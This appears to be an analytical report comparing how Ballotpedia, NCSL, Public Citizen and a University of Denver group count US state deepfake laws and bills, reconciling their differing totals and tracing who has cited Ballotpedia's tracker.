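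There is a strong case for calling deepfake laws bipartisan, if that means states run by either party pass them. CAID points out that Alabama, Oregon and Wisconsin all passed election deepfake laws in the same legislative cycle. Alabama was a Republican trifecta, Oregon was a Democratic one and Wisconsin had a divided government. Divided governments also passed one deepfake law per state in early 2025, the same rate as Democratic trifectas, which would be surprising if the parties disagreed sharply.

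CAID's bill counts are less persuasive evidence that the issue crosses party lines. It cites Oklahoma's 13 bills and South Carolina's 12, but its five most active states, New York (49), California (36), New Jersey (31), Massachusetts (23) and Illinois (21), were all Democratic trifectas in 2025. Interest in the subject is widespread, but bill filing still leans Democratic.

Republican governors have also vetoed some bills, from both Democratic and Republican legislatures. Virginia's Democratic legislature passed two election deepfake bills in February 2025, and the governor vetoed both in March. Louisiana's governor had vetoed two bills from a Republican legislature the year before. Public Citizen's claim covers only states where a law passed, so the Virginia bills don't contradict it.

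Maryland's 2026 law is harder to reconcile with Public Citizen's claim, because LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists six sponsors, all Democrats, and labels it a partisan bill. The claim could still be true if it refers to votes, since legislators can vote for a bill they didn't sponsor, but Public Citizen's table gives only each bill's status. Checking the claim would require looking up how each party voted on every law.

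## How the counts compare with other trackers, and who has used them

In July 2026 Ballotpedia counted 33 states that had passed a political deepfake law. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), an association that provides research and training for state lawmakers, had counted 31 a month earlier. Public Citizen's table of election deepfake bills gives no total, but it lists at least one enacted bill for 33 states.

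Ballotpedia's count of 33 includes Massachusetts and Hawaii, whose laws are no longer in effect. NCSL also counts Hawaii but leaves out Massachusetts.

### The two missing states

Curi and Deehan break NCSL's total into 29 states with laws in effect and two, California and Hawaii, whose laws courts have struck down. They describe Massachusetts as having no law, which accounts for one of the two states missing from NCSL's count, so NCSL must also leave out another state that Ballotpedia counts.

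An older NCSL list helps to identify it. *Deepfakes in Elections*, Underhill and Kuckuk's slides for Vermont legislators from about April 2025, lists 23 states, though it names Idaho twice and the second entry is almost certainly Indiana. By the end of that month, Public Citizen listed 24 states with an enacted bill, the same 23 plus Massachusetts. Montana, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Rhode Island then passed laws in 2025, followed by Louisiana, Maine, Maryland, Tennessee and Vermont in 2026. Adding those nine to NCSL's 23 gives 32, which is one too many.

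The extra state is probably Pennsylvania. Public Citizen counts its SB 649, enacted in July 2025, as an election deepfake law. But it also lists two other Pennsylvania bills on the subject, one that passed the state House in June 2025 and one introduced in May 2026. Legislators would have had less reason to introduce the 2026 bill if SB 649 already covered campaigns, so NCSL may not count SB 649 as an election law. The other candidate is Louisiana, whose law passed only in June 2026, perhaps too late for NCSL to include it. However, the Kansas Press Association article, which relies on NCSL's count, uses Louisiana as its main example of a state that requires disclosure.

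Ballotpedia almost certainly counts Pennsylvania. The table below compares Ballotpedia's totals with the number of states that had enacted a bill by each date, according to Public Citizen's table.

| Date | Ballotpedia | Public Citizen's table | NCSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 17 | 17 | |
| January 2025 | 21 | 21 | |
| April 2025 | | 24 | 23 |
| July 2025 | 28 | 28 | |
| April 2026 | 31 | 31 | |
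| June–July 2026 | 33 | 33 | 31 |

Ballotpedia's and Public Citizen's counts match on all five dates for which both have a figure. Without Pennsylvania, Public Citizen's count for July 2025 would be 27. If the two lists were different, five matching totals would be hard to explain by chance. Ryan and Public Citizen also name the same three new states for early 2026.

The trackers therefore agree on nearly every state. They differ on whether to count an expired law and, probably, on whether one Pennsylvania law counts as an election law. There was a similar gap in early 2025, when R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025) counted 20 states and Ballotpedia counted 21. Massachusetts may explain that gap too, since its law expired on 1 February.

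NCSL's figure of 29 is the most useful of these numbers for someone who wants to know where a law applies today, though it predates the September 2026 ruling on Montana's law.

The trackers also sort the laws differently. Of NCSL's 31 states, 28 require disclosure and three (Maryland, Minnesota and Texas) prohibit certain deepfakes even with a warning. Ballotpedia counts four states without a disclosure exception because it treats California as a state with a ban, while NCSL's slides put California with the disclosure states. California has passed five election deepfake laws, so either label is defensible. CAID, the University of Denver group, gives South Dakota as an example of an outright prohibition, while NCSL lists it under disclosure.

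### Counting bills

The trackers' counts differ much more for bills than for laws. Ballotpedia's sponsor figures for 2025 add up to 335 bills, including those carried over from 2024, while CAID counts 125 bills introduced in 2025.

| Source | Period | Bills |
|---|---|---|
| Ballotpedia | 2025, with carried-over bills | 335 |
| CAID | 2025, introduced | 125 |
| Ballotpedia | 2019 to June 2024 | about 430 |
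| Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo | 2019 to 2024 | 319 |
| CAID | 2019 to April 2026 | more than 400 |

Carried-over bills can't explain much of the gap for 2025. Most two-year legislative terms begin in an odd-numbered year, so most bills from 2024 died when the term ended. Virginia and New Jersey are exceptions, and Public Citizen lists bills from both that carried over into 2025. But New York and Texas alone had 68 bills in Ballotpedia's 2025 data, more than half of CAID's national total.

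The main reason is probably CAID's method, which runs bill data from Plural Policy, the company behind the OpenStates database, through a keyword classifier. To count as a deepfake bill, a bill must match at least one of four concepts (deepfake media, synthetic media, digital replica or morphed image) and contain at least one of the classifier's core AI keywords. Ballotpedia adds manual review, so its staff may catch a bill with unusual wording.

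CAID found no deepfake bills in Indiana, Maine or Michigan, although all three have passed deepfake laws. Michigan's laws on sexually explicit deepfakes came eight months before CAID's data ends, and Public Citizen lists election deepfake laws in all three states.

Wording could explain some of these misses. The passages 404 Media quotes from Michigan's 2025 law spell "deep fake" as two words, so a search for "deepfake" might miss it. A Montana Legislature memo describes Indiana's 2024 law as covering "fabricated media", which is not one of CAID's four concepts. Underhill and Kuckuk found that some states' election deepfake laws don't mention AI, and such laws could fail the second test. But wording seems unlikely to explain why every bill in three states was missed over seven years. The data for those states may have been incomplete.

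CAID also describes its yearly figures inconsistently. In one passage of its analysis, it gives 125 as the number of bills that all states introduced in 2025, but in another it says this figure covers only states whose sessions follow the calendar year. The second description fits the other numbers better, because CAID's counts for 2022 to 2025 (1, 59, 42 and 125) add up to 227, far below its overall total of more than 400. Bills from before 2022 and from early 2026 make up part of the difference, but CAID says that only a few states were active in the early years.

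CAID's yearly counts fall from 59 bills to 42 in 2024, whereas Ballotpedia had already counted 294 bills for that year by June. Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo (2025), in *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States*, also found a surge in 2024, so CAID is the outlier among the three.

CAID also appears to miss most of the laws. Its table of bills by type includes only about 23 that passed, while Ballotpedia had counted 174 deepfake laws by July 2025. According to CAID's text, more than two dozen states have passed an election deepfake law, which is more than the table includes for all types. Its estimate that about 8% of regulatory bills pass is therefore probably too low. Ballotpedia's figures imply a rate of about 19% for 2025 (64 ÷ 335), even though they stop mid-year.

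CAID identified roughly 130 election bills since 2019 by keywords in their titles. Public Citizen's table of election bills has nearly 190 entries, with at least one for every state, and some entries combine two companion bills.

### The study of 319 bills

Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo published their study in the *Journal of Information Policy*. They sorted the 319 bills by theme and mapped their status, sponsors and spread across the states. Most of the bills dealt with political or sexually explicit content, as in Ballotpedia's data. They call the states' approach fragmented and name California, Texas and Virginia as the first states to pass deepfake laws, in 2019.

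The study's total is about a quarter lower than Ballotpedia's, although it covers a slightly longer period. The authors may have used a narrower definition, merged companion bills or collected their data earlier in 2024. The abstract does not name the database the bills came from, so the study can't be counted as a use of Ballotpedia's tracker. The abstract also describes the bills as coming from all 50 states but gives 48 as the number of states with at least one bill.

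### Why Michigan was not the 48th state

404 Media called Michigan the 48th state with a deepfake law. That number appears to be Ballotpedia's total of 47 plus Michigan, though the article doesn't name a source for it.

Michigan was already one of the 47 because of HB 5144, an election law that Public Citizen dates to November 2023. MultiState's *Deepfakes in Electoral Campaigns* confirms that the state that year passed a package of bills on the harms of AI in elections.

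The 2025 laws were Michigan's first on sexually explicit deepfakes, so they raised the number of states with such laws to 46 but did not change the overall total. The 404 Media article is mostly about sexual deepfakes, for which "46th state" would have been correct. The same mistake is easy to make with any of Ballotpedia's figures, because a state can be new to one list when it is already on another.

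### Errors on Ballotpedia's own pages

The most serious inconsistency is in the number of states whose laws cover both children and adults. Ballotpedia's January 2026 overview page lists 18, but its second annual report had already counted 33. The figure of 18 probably dates from late 2024, since the count was 12 in June of that year.

The page implied that 28 of the 46 states with a law on sexually explicit deepfakes protected only children or only adults, but the correct number was at most 13.

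The other discrepancies are minor. The overview page dates the second report to 22 July 2025, but the press release is dated 30 July. The page also lists sexual material and political communications as the most common subjects of deepfake laws. According to Ballotpedia's press release, that ranking covers all laws since 2019. In the first half of 2025, states passed nine laws on technology companies and eight on political communications.

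That release also calls the tracker "first-of-its-kind". It may have been the first to combine free searching, tags and party labels, but it was not the first list of state deepfake bills. The second report's footnotes cite an NCSL list of 2024 deepfake bills dated 7 May 2024, seven weeks before the tracker launched.

### Who has used the tracker

There is little public evidence of independent use of the tracker. The clearest example is the UMBC guide, which the National Science Foundation helped fund. It lists the tracker alongside databases from NCSL and Public Citizen to help readers find them, but doesn't use the tracker's figures to support an argument.

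At least one news article appears to have used Ballotpedia's figures without naming it. Biometric Update's *Congress, states crack down on AI sexual deepfakes* reported that 28 states had political deepfake laws "as of July 10" and that 47 had a deepfake law of some kind by late July 2025. Both numbers match Ballotpedia's, and 10 July was the cut-off date for its second report. The article used them to contrast state activity with the lack of a federal law on campaign deepfakes. 404 Media's "48th state" may also draw on Ballotpedia's count, but this is less certain.

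Many other pages that name the tracker are copies of Ballotpedia's announcements. Ballotpedia distributed its 2025 press release through a newswire, and a local newspaper's website republished it. A German financial news site republished the 2026 release. BillTrack50's repost of the launch announcement and Graves's column for PBS also came from Ballotpedia. These pages spread the figures, but they don't show that a journalist or researcher chose the tracker over another source.

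Several writers outside Ballotpedia put the number of states with election deepfake laws in 2026 at 31 instead of Ballotpedia's 33. Curi and Deehan built their article around a map of NCSL's data. In the Kansas Press Association article, an AI policy scholar at the University of Denver mentions the university's own tracker but takes the number of states from NCSL. Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026) also use 31 in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, which argues against such laws. They think the laws often define the technology too narrowly to work or so broadly that they cover ordinary photo editing.

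### What legislators used

The legislative documents that cite a tracker cite NCSL or Public Citizen. Vermont's legislature, which passed an election deepfake law in March 2026, heard from Underhill and Kuckuk, who both work for NCSL. Their slides list NCSL's pages and three databases of deepfake incidents as further reading, but not Ballotpedia's tracker. The Utah legislature's documents include *Deepfakes in Elections*, which contains Kuckuk's version of the slides. The Montana memo, which summarises other states' laws, also lists NCSL as a source, but it dates from May 2024, a month before Ballotpedia's tracker existed.

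Alaska's legislature received its figures from an advocate. The Alaska Legislature's early 2025 presentation, *A.I. Deepfakes And Chatbots*, reports that 21 states had passed election deepfake laws and links to Public Citizen's tracker. The last slide lists Ilana Beller, who maintains that tracker, as the contact. The presentation also recommends provisions for a good law, including a disclosure rule and an exemption for satire, and links to Public Citizen's model law on intimate deepfakes.

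The presentation's counts were close to Ballotpedia's. Ballotpedia also counted 21 states with political deepfake laws in January 2025. For intimate deepfakes, the presentation gave 30 states plus one that had just passed a law, and Ballotpedia gave 32. The presentation did not lead to an election deepfake law in Alaska. By June 2026, two bills there had failed and a third had passed both chambers, but without its deepfake provision.

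No known court brief or committee testimony cites Ballotpedia's tracker. NCSL has an advantage with legislators because it exists to serve legislatures and sends staff to brief them. Public Citizen campaigns for particular bills, which gives it a reason to appear before committees. Ballotpedia neither briefs legislatures nor campaigns for bills. Some use of its tracker probably goes unrecorded, since a legislative aide who finds a bill through a database will usually cite the bill itself.

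### The federal moratorium

No speech, letter or testimony from the 2025 debate over a federal ban on state AI regulation is known to cite the tracker either, although it could have shown how many existing laws the ban might affect.

This is partly because Ballotpedia published its second report a few weeks after the Senate voted to remove the ban. The live tracker and the 2024 report were available before the vote, but their totals were lower.

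Ballotpedia made the connection itself after the vote, in the report and its press release. NCSL was better placed to use such figures during the debate because part of its job is to lobby Congress for the states, while Ballotpedia describes itself as neutral on the issues.
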